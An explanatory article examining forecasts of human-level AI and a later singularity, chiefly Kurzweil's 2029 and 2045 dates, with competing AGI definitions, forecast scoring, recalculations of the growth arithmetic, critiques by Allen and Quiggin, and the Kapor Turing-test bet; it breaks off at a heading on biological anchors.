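# Dates for human-level AI and a later singularity: where they come from and how far they can be trusted

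## What does a date for human-level AI or a singularity claim?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasts of its arrival go back to the early decades of computing. Some forecasters add a later date for a "singularity", a point when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that forecasts made before it fail. The best-known pair of dates comes from the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045, the same years he gave in 2005. Other forecasters name only a date for human-level AI, or give odds over a range of years.

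Anyone who gives one date for human-level AI and a later one for the singularity is predicting both when human-level AI will arrive and how long after that the singularity will come. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045, are sixteen years apart. If human-level AI came in 2035 instead and the interval held, the singularity would move to 2051. A forecaster who kept 2045 would be shortening the interval to ten years and should explain why. The singularity date is more uncertain than the date for human-level AI, because an error in either the arrival year or the interval can make it wrong. Human-level AI could also arrive on time without a singularity ever following.

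### What counts as human-level AI

Much of the spread between published dates comes from differences in the threshold being predicted. The threshold is usually called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term whose meaning has changed more than once. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used it for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object to the comparison with the brain because today's language models succeed without depending on human-like learning. From 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel spread the term among computer scientists with a plainer meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks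 people can typically do. The term has since spread beyond the technical literature, and its meaning "has slipped", according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

Surveys of AI researchers use stricter wording. Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the largest of them, ask when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation is fully automatable. For both questions, they tell respondents to consider what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them, and to ignore roles such as jury service where being human is the qualification.

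The abbreviation HLMI also has a looser meaning. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and researchers checked, attaches this wording to the date from the Grace survey, which had asked about the harder threshold. The report also treats FAOL as if it required economic deployment. Such errors matter because the wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. The Grace survey's median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

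Legg has set a lower bar. He separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* also describes his proposed test for minimal AGI. The system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people then search for a weak point for months, with full access to every detail of the system, and must fail to find one. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, objects to Legg's threshold. When Legg wrote that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that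 this was a subtle redefinition which moved the goalposts.

Other thresholds sit above or beside these:

- OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most".
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, among them reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with long-term memory a severe weakness.
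- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test", in which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid for. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks it as harder than Goertzel's proposal that a robot enroll at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

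Suppose a company builds a program that writes letters, keeps accounts, plans lessons and fixes ordinary software as well as a typical person, but has no body and costs $300 an hour to run. It could qualify as minimal AGI. It would not be HLMI, because it costs more than most workers and cannot lay bricks. It would not be TED-AI either, because the best accountants and programmers still outperform it. Two forecasters who read the evidence correctly would therefore disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived that year if they used different definitions.

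In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, had warned against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. Astra did less well on tests of practical computer work, scoring 72.6 percent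 on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society adds that abilities spread over two systems do not show that either one has them all, a complication that few definitions deal with. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. Legg said that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

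A date can also refer to different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first installed electric power. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be different for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, has made a prominent forecast about effects. Its median member expects AI by 2040 to rank with a "technology of the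 century", but this forecast can't be used as a date for when machines will match people.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the ideas behind the word "singularity". The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument starts with a machine well above human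 level, so it does not cover how long AI would take to get there from human level. That time is part of the interval between human-level AI and a singularity.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word in its modern sense in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He emphasized the limits of prediction. Once minds greater than human ones drive events, Vinge argued, people's models of the future stop applying, and people can foresee what follows no better than an animal can foresee human affairs. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of the routes he described. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biology might improve the human brain. On Vinge's account, a singularity could in principle come without human-level AI before it.

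In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a merger of humans with AI, in which layers of virtual neurons in the cloud would expand human brains and add millions of times the computing power that biology supplies. He borrows the term from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for how hard such a shift is to comprehend in advance, and says that rates of change will not become infinite. He is more hopeful than Vinge that people could keep up, because he thinks those who merge with AI would improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt.

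The same forecast gives different dates for the singularity depending on which of these meanings is used. According to the cover text of Kurzweil's book, AI will become "superintelligent" during the 2030s, vastly beyond people by almost every measure, and the merger will follow by 2045. A reader who used the word as Good or Vinge did would therefore date the singularity up to fifteen years earlier than Kurzweil does. Kurzweil's version is also the easiest to check, because an observer could confirm a working link between brains and cloud computers, while the day forecasting stopped working would be much harder to identify.

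"Singularity" is now used even more loosely. After a run of results in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) asked whether the singularity had come. It concluded that the world is not yet in a "post-human Singularity", since people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Researchers at the laboratories more often avoid the word and write about artificial superintelligence. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, lists four paths from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last is Good's loop, so someone can forecast superintelligence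 without predicting an intelligence explosion.

### A single year or a spread of years

A point date is a single named year, and it can be read in several ways. "Human-level AI in 2040" might mean that 2040 is the most likely single year, that arrival is as likely before 2040 as after it, or that the forecaster would be surprised if it took any longer. These readings give different years because the possible dates extend much further after the forecast year than before it, since a technology can be delayed by fifty years but can't arrive in the past. The most likely year therefore tends to be earlier than the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance of arrival. Two people with identical beliefs can publish different dates if one reports the most likely year and the other the median.

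A probability distribution removes the ambiguity by giving the probability of arrival by each year. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, might both give 2040 as their median. Ana puts 10 percent on arrival by 2036 and 90 percent by 2044. Ben puts 10 percent on arrival by 2029 and 90 percent by 2090, with some of the remainder on "never". Their point dates would be identical, but the difference matters to a government deciding what to prepare for in the next three years, because Ben gives a one-in-ten chance of arrival in that time and Ana gives almost none.

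The spread of opinion in a group is separate from the uncertainty of any one member, and a median alone doesn't show that spread. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower.

### How to score a forecast

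Probabilities can be checked against what happens, given enough of them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. For N forecasts, with p the stated probability and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the average squared error:

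Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and four of the first five happen but only one of the last five does.

| Forecaster | Probability for each of the first five | Probability for each of the last five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Measured | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Certain | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

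The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but has no discrimination. The measured forecaster is calibrated and tells the two groups apart. The certain forecaster separates them equally well but is overconfident, and each of the two misses adds a full penalty point before averaging.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so on the Millennium Prize question an expert who had said 81 percent scores (0.81 − 1)², or about 0.04, and one who had said 30 percent scores 0.49. A single question isn't enough to tell whether the better score came from insight or from a habit of giving high odds on everything AI might do.

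This difficulty is severe for dates for human-level AI. A single date without a probability can't be given a Brier score. A probability distribution over dates yields many statements that can be scored ("by 2030", "by 2031" and so on), but they all depend on one event, so misjudging that event can make many of them wrong at once. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone judging such a date has to rely on indirect evidence: the reasoning behind it, the record of similar forecasts, and the forecaster's results on other questions.

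### Dates on offer in December 2026

The newest statements come from Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, or roughly by 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, but other outlets recorded longer windows, so the size of the shift is uncertain. By AGI Hassabis means the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what was known by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This standard is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal kind. In a September essay, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google also require AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that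 current systems still fail at some basic tasks and expect those gaps "to be closed soon", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

Legg's forecast is for the lower threshold, minimal AGI. In the interview that The Decoder reported, he gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two DeepMind founders' forecasts are therefore further apart than they seem. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, after the window Hassabis gives for a similar standard.

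| Forecaster | Threshold | Date and its form | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2024) | Computers reach human-level intelligence | By 2029; point date | Merger of people with AI, around 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey (answers from 2023) | HLMI: machines, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047; median | FAOL: every occupation automatable, 2116; median |
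| AI Futures Project | TED-AI: at least equal to the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Distribution from a model (figures under "What other models produce dates for human-level AI?") | Superintelligence, from the same model |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | Full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 to 2029; range without probabilities | None in the same statement |
| Legg (November 2026) | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028; a single probability | Full AGI, three to six years after minimal AGI (earlier interview) |

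## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil derived both dates from the falling price of computation. For 2029, he estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, extended the price trend until that much power was cheap, and added some years for developing the software. For 2045, he extended the same trend until the computers built in a single year would have far more computing power than all human brains combined. Checking the arithmetic shows that 2045 requires much faster growth than Kurzweil himself has reported.

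### The law of accelerating returns

In the mid-1960s the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, now usually put at eighteen months to two years. Kurzweil treats this trend, known as Moore's law, as part of a longer one. He tracks price-performance, the number of calculations per second (cps) that a fixed sum of money buys, and finds that it grew exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one of them neared its limits, engineers moved to another. He therefore expects the growth to continue after transistors can't shrink any further.

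He argues that computers get exponentially cheaper because each generation makes the next one easier to design, and he calls this explanation the law of accelerating returns. A statement of the law in the mailing-list post *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* adds that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book describes the result as faster than exponential. If computing per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but if the doubling time also shrinks from a year to six months over that decade, it grows more than ten-thousandfold.

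Kurzweil also makes the broader claim that the overall rate of technical change doubles every decade. On that basis he expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This claim is hard to test because there is no unit for general progress. His two dates depend on the price of computation, which can be measured.

Kurzweil argues that the overall trend is predictable, despite the obvious objection that nobody can foresee inventions. He agrees that predicting which company, product or technical standard will win is close to impossible, but he compares the trend to a gas, whose pressure and temperature physicists can predict very well even though they can't follow one molecule. The comparison works only if many independent efforts push in the same direction. That is a fair description of the chip industry, but it is less clearly true of the search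 for software that thinks.

### The calculation behind 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument from the book. With the multiplication filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A computer needs about 10^16 cps to do what a human brain does. Ten billion people, a round number for the world's population, therefore amount to 10^26 cps.
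2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps, or ten brains' worth.
3. The world spent more than $10^11 a year on computation in 2005 and will spend $10^12 a year by 2030. That sum is a billion times $1,000, so each year's purchases will add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. The same yearly spending will then add 10^35 cps, a billion times the human total.

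Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step, in 2045. He does not place it in the early 2030s, when machines would first match humanity's total, because he thinks that would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough.

Kurzweil's 2045 date is when he expects computing hardware to reach a certain quantity. But he describes the singularity as machines redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles until people without enhancements can't follow. None of the four steps measures how fast machines redesign themselves, so he must also assume that a billionfold surplus of computing power and runaway redesign arrive at about the same time. Other forecasters have since modeled this self-improvement feedback directly.

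### The argument for 2029

The hardware part of the 2029 argument starts from the same estimate of 10^16 cps per brain. Supercomputers had reached 10^14 cps when Kurzweil wrote, and he expected them to reach 10^16 around 2010. He thought that much computing power would cost about $1,000 by 2020. He acknowledged that some estimates of the brain's computing power were a hundred times lower than his. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in full detail would take 10^19 cps, a thousand times his figure for the brain.

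He expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, and to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling roughly every year. Researchers had already built mathematical models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was simulating about 10,000 cortical neurons with tens of millions of connections. He concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. Engineers would add the brain's methods to existing AI techniques, without having to copy any particular person's brain, and would have a machine that could pass for human in conversation by the end of the decade.

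Kurzweil's argument about software is much looser than his argument about hardware. AI Impacts points out that he shows brain research growing quickly but never measures how many years of work remain. A yearly doubling of scanner resolution gives no date unless we also know what resolution is enough and how long it takes to turn a scan into an understanding of how thought works. The 2029 date depends on Kurzweil's judgment that the software will be finished ten years after the hardware becomes cheap.

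### How much 2045 depends on the growth rate

Between the second step and the fourth, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold, from 10^17 to 10^26 cps, which is about 30 doublings. For that to happen between 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months.

Kurzweil has never reported a rate that fast. Around the time the book appeared, he wrote that information technology doubled in power about every year, or a billionfold in thirty years. Four years later, in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the phones of the day with the computer he had used as a student at MIT in the 1960s. He counted a billionfold gain per dollar and predicted another in the next 25 years, which works out to a doubling every ten months. By 2024 he put the doubling time for digital computing at about sixteen months. The economist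 John Quiggin used a more cautious rate in his assessment of the book, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), with chip speed and memory doubling every two years.

The table below is an independent calculation, not Kurzweil's. It starts from his figure of 10^17 cps per $1,000, placed in 2032, and holds yearly spending at $10^12. Each cell gives the year whose new computers would exceed the combined computing capacity of all human brains by the stated factor.

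| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Origin of the rate | A thousandfold | A millionfold | A billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | What a billionfold by 2045 requires | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| 10 months | Kurzweil's expectation in 2009 | 2040 | 2049 | 2057 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2005 | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2024 | 2045 | 2059 | 2072 |
| 24 months | Quiggin's rate in 2005 | 2052 | 2072 | 2092 |

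At the sixteen-month rate, 2045 is right for a thousandfold surplus but 27 years too early for a billionfold one. That rate also has the most evidence behind it, because Kurzweil bases his figures on the best price-performance achieved by real machines up to 2023.

His natural answer is that the doubling time will shrink, as the law of accelerating returns predicts. Figures in the 2024 book allow a rough test. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as in 1959, and 11,200 times as much as in 2005. Taking 2023 as the end point, the doubling time averaged about 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and about 16 months afterward. This gives the law some support, but the doubling time fell by only a fifth between two periods whose midpoints are more than thirty years apart. Even if it fell to a year by 2032, which would be a marked improvement, a billionfold gain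 by 2045 would then require it to keep falling smoothly to less than three months.

The starting point looks early too. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps by 2020. If computing per dollar grew 11,200-fold between 2005 and 2023, reaching 10^16 cps even by 2023 would have required $1,000 to buy about 10^12 cps in 2005. He put that year's personal computers at "more than" 10^9. The comparison is rough, because the kind of operation counted differs between machines, but it would have to be off by several hundredfold for the forecast to hold. If $1,000 reaches 10^17 cps later than 2032, every date in the table becomes later by the same number of years.

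Errors in the other inputs shift the date more when growth is slow. Suppose the brain needs 10^19 cps, Kurzweil's own high estimate, instead of 10^16. The threshold rises a thousandfold, which takes ten more doublings. This delays the date by about four years at one doubling every five months, thirteen years at one every sixteen months, and twenty years at one every two years. At the sixteen-month rate, a tenfold increase in spending brings each date forward by four and a half years, and a hundredfold increase, which would absorb nearly all of today's world economy, by about nine.

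### Why a billion?

AI Impacts raise the more basic objection that Kurzweil gives no reason for the billionfold threshold. He estimates that the machines built each year in the early 2030s would match the capacity of the entire human species and have advantages people lack, such as perfect recall and the ability to work at full capacity all the time. It is unclear why that would not already transform human life. AI Impacts suggest that a billionfold surplus might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. In that case, 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity, which could come at any time before then. The growth rates in the table would then move the latest date back but provide little information about the most likely one.

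Two other gaps on AI Impacts' list matter less. Kurzweil counts only the computers made in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. With a sixteen-month doubling time and constant spending, the machines from all earlier years add up to about one and a half times the newest year's output, so counting them would move the date by less than two years. AI Impacts also note that machines could be better than brains in several respects and still be worse overall.

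Computing power is also an uncertain measure of intelligence. In his review, John Q used weather forecasting as an example of a problem in which each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power. If most hard problems are like that, thirty doublings, or about a billion times the computing power, would bring thirty steps of about the same size. That would be useful, but it would not be a billion times the intelligence.

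### Can hardware supply the software?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, published the best-known reply to Kurzweil, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes it. Allen accepted that computers would keep improving but denied that the necessary software would arrive by 2045. Researchers could get it by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain from scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen wrote that science moves irregularly and shows no sign of exponential acceleration. It also runs into what he called a "complexity brake" (AI Impacts write "complexity break"): the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, he argued, because a scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.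 He thought that efforts to build AI from scratch would face the same brake.

AI Impacts found that Allen's article did not offer enough evidence to settle the matter. Allen said that progress was slow and that much remained to be done, but he measured neither, so he could not show that the work would take more than 34 years. Kurzweil's case for the software has the same weakness, so it does not show that the work will take 34 years or less.

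Events since then have counted against both accounts. Engineers took Allen's third route, building AI from scratch, and trained large neural networks on text and other data. As Kurzweil notes, AI has since written essays, passed bar exams and turned plain-language instructions into computer code, and many of its breakthroughs came sooner than experts expected. Allen was too pessimistic about AI research. But the engineers did not use the complete models of the brain that Kurzweil had expected by the mid-2020s. In 2024 Kurzweil described deep learning, the method behind these networks, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for abstract thought. That description compares results, but in 2005 he had also predicted how engineers would achieve them, with brain scanning first and software afterward. Human-level AI by 2029 would not confirm that part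 of his reasoning.

### Quiggin's economic test

In his review, Quiggin dismissed much of the 2005 book, including its claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology, but he took the argument from Moore's law seriously. He asked what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing over twenty years would do to an economy. If computers mostly did the same things as before, only faster and almost for free, their contribution to economic growth would fade toward zero. But digital methods might take over more and more of what people produce, and the affected sectors would then start to grow at the pace of computing. Quiggin wrote that this had already happened in telecommunications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent a year around 1990.

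Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1 percent. If p is the price and ε the elasticity, and ε stays constant, then

total spending on computation is proportional to p^(1 − ε).

If the price of computing halves, spending on it rises by 41 percent with an elasticity of 1.5, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy, but falls by 29 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Computing keeps a stable share, with the overall economy growing at its usual rate of about 3 percent, only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a knife-edge result because a small change in one number leads to a completely different outcome. In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be a little above 1. He was not convinced that a singularity was near, but he thought that even a small chance of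 such growth was worth planning for.

Kurzweil's calculation has the world spending $1 trillion a year on computation in the early 2030s and the same amount in the mid-2040s, after the price has fallen by a factor of a billion. Leaving aside growth in incomes, constant spending at a falling price means that the price elasticity of demand is exactly 1. In Quiggin's analysis, the economy then carries on much as before. A forecaster who expects machines to transform the economy should also expect spending on them to rise steeply, so spending is useful to watch.

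Quiggin has reposted the review twice in recent months. In October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) remarked that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims now made about AI and growth. The post's subtitle compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Quiggin (2026) was more careful in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, posted on November 29. He wrote that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents become real. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money now going into data centers will be lost. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure". The fusion comparison is weaker than his economic argument, since the forecasters who name 2028 or 2029 no longer put superhuman AI 20 years away.

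The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* applies a related check to Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that the debts worrying Americans at the time would look tiny by 2040 beside the wealth the economy had created. More than half of that period has passed, and the essay asks readers whether the claim feels true. Someone who believes in accelerating growth can consistently reply that most of the gain should come near the end, but then the forecast can't be shown wrong until shortly before 2040.

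### What the argument got right

Kurzweil's central claim about hardware has held up better than many people expected. In 2005 John Q reported that transistors were on course to become smaller than atoms within about 15 years, and that the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. Kurzweil answered such worries by saying that new kinds of hardware would take over. By his figures, computing per dollar has since grown about a hundred times more than those plans covered, although growth per dollar and growth per chip are somewhat different measures.

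His choice of method was sensible too. Peter (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, credited Kurzweil with a good case that extending trends like Moore's law beats most other ways of forecasting. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggested judging how far to trust such a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently. Moore's law does well on this test, because it is hard to think of an event that would have stopped it as long as industrial civilization and perhaps free markets survived. Grand patterns in human history do worse, because the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions could easily have been different. Kurzweil's law combines both kinds of trend, putting biological evolution, technology and computing into a single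 pattern. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters who group things this way seldom justify it, and that the main support for Kurzweil's law is his own expertise. They also had volunteers score his earlier predictions, which turned out to be surprisingly good, though he had rated them too generously.

He was also right that cheap computation would matter enormously for AI. Training a modern language model takes more computation than any laboratory could have paid for in 2005. In 1999, when many observers thought that machines would never reach human level, Kurzweil predicted that they would do so in 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now gives about the same date. The hardware trend only partly explains how Kurzweil arrived at a date so close to Hassabis's, because nobody could have worked out from the trend alone whether the software would take ten years longer than the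 hardware or forty.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer, and the computer passes if they can't reliably tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

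Turing left most of the details open. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules that the two men agreed:

- A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose, appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human.
- Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
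- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.
- The computer has to meet both conditions before the end of 2029. It may lie about its history, and so may the foils.

These conditions are far stricter than a few minutes of chat. Even a machine that imitated people perfectly could fail a trial by bad luck, because it must rank as at least as human as two out of three real people. But the test covers only conversation by text. A machine could win Kurzweil his bet without being able to do every job, so winning would not show whether HLMI, the survey researchers' threshold, had arrived.

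The rules have already helped rule out a weak claim. In 2014 some people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil talked to it and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he predicted a long period of doubtful claims before a real success. Rejecting the claim went against his own interest, since a looser standard would have let him claim victory.

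Forecasters on the website Metaculus lean toward Kurzweil. The site's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85 percent in September 2025. A separate question, on when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose it, had a central estimate of April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. Kapor would win the bet if the AI passed a year later than the central estimate.

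### What Kurzweil has kept and changed

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates and writes that the world has stayed "on schedule". He still ties 2029 to the Turing test. To pass, he says, a machine would have to hide how much better than people it was at most things, since solving any math problem instantly would give it away. He also notes that the Metaculus consensus, which had hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s, matched his 2029 date by May 2022 and later moved earlier. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by both years in a *Guardian* interview about the book.

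The meaning of the later date has changed more than the date itself. In 2005 the singularity was the year in which newly built machines would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In a later statement that *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes, it became the point when people multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In 2024 Kurzweil kept the merger but lowered the factor to "many millions-fold". Spread over the whole population, a millionfold gain requires a thousand times less computing power than the 2005 threshold, so at a sixteen-month doubling time it would be reached about thirteen years sooner. But Kurzweil's reported doubling time lengthened from about twelve months to sixteen over the same period, which nearly cancels the effect of the lower threshold. The table gives 2062 for the 2005 threshold at the 2005 rate and 2059 for a millionfold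 gain at the 2024 rate, both later than 2045.

The merger also requires a technology that the original calculation did not need. Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. That depends on surgery or nanotechnology, clinical trials and people's willingness to have it done, none of which follows the price of computer chips. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, expects brain-computer interfaces to improve greatly, but thinks what Kurzweil has in mind may take many decades or even centuries. He also doubts that people will ever look back on a single moment as the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI advances unevenly across them.

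The two dates still circulate unchanged. In November 2026 the Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* column on Kurzweil by Orf (2026) under the title *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years"), that is, by 2045. Orf writes that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to machines capable of a trillion operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the 10^16 calculations per second in the 2005 book.

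## What other models produce dates for human-level AI?

To arrive at 2029, Kurzweil started with the computing power of one human brain and added about ten years for the software. Later forecasters have tried to calculate the whole date. Some estimate how much computation it takes to train a human-level system and when a company could afford it. Others use the decades of unsuccessful research to estimate the chance of success in the next few years. The newest models extend trends in what AI systems can do. Each method still needs at least one number that nobody has measured, and the forecaster's estimate of that number affects the date most.

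### Biological anchors

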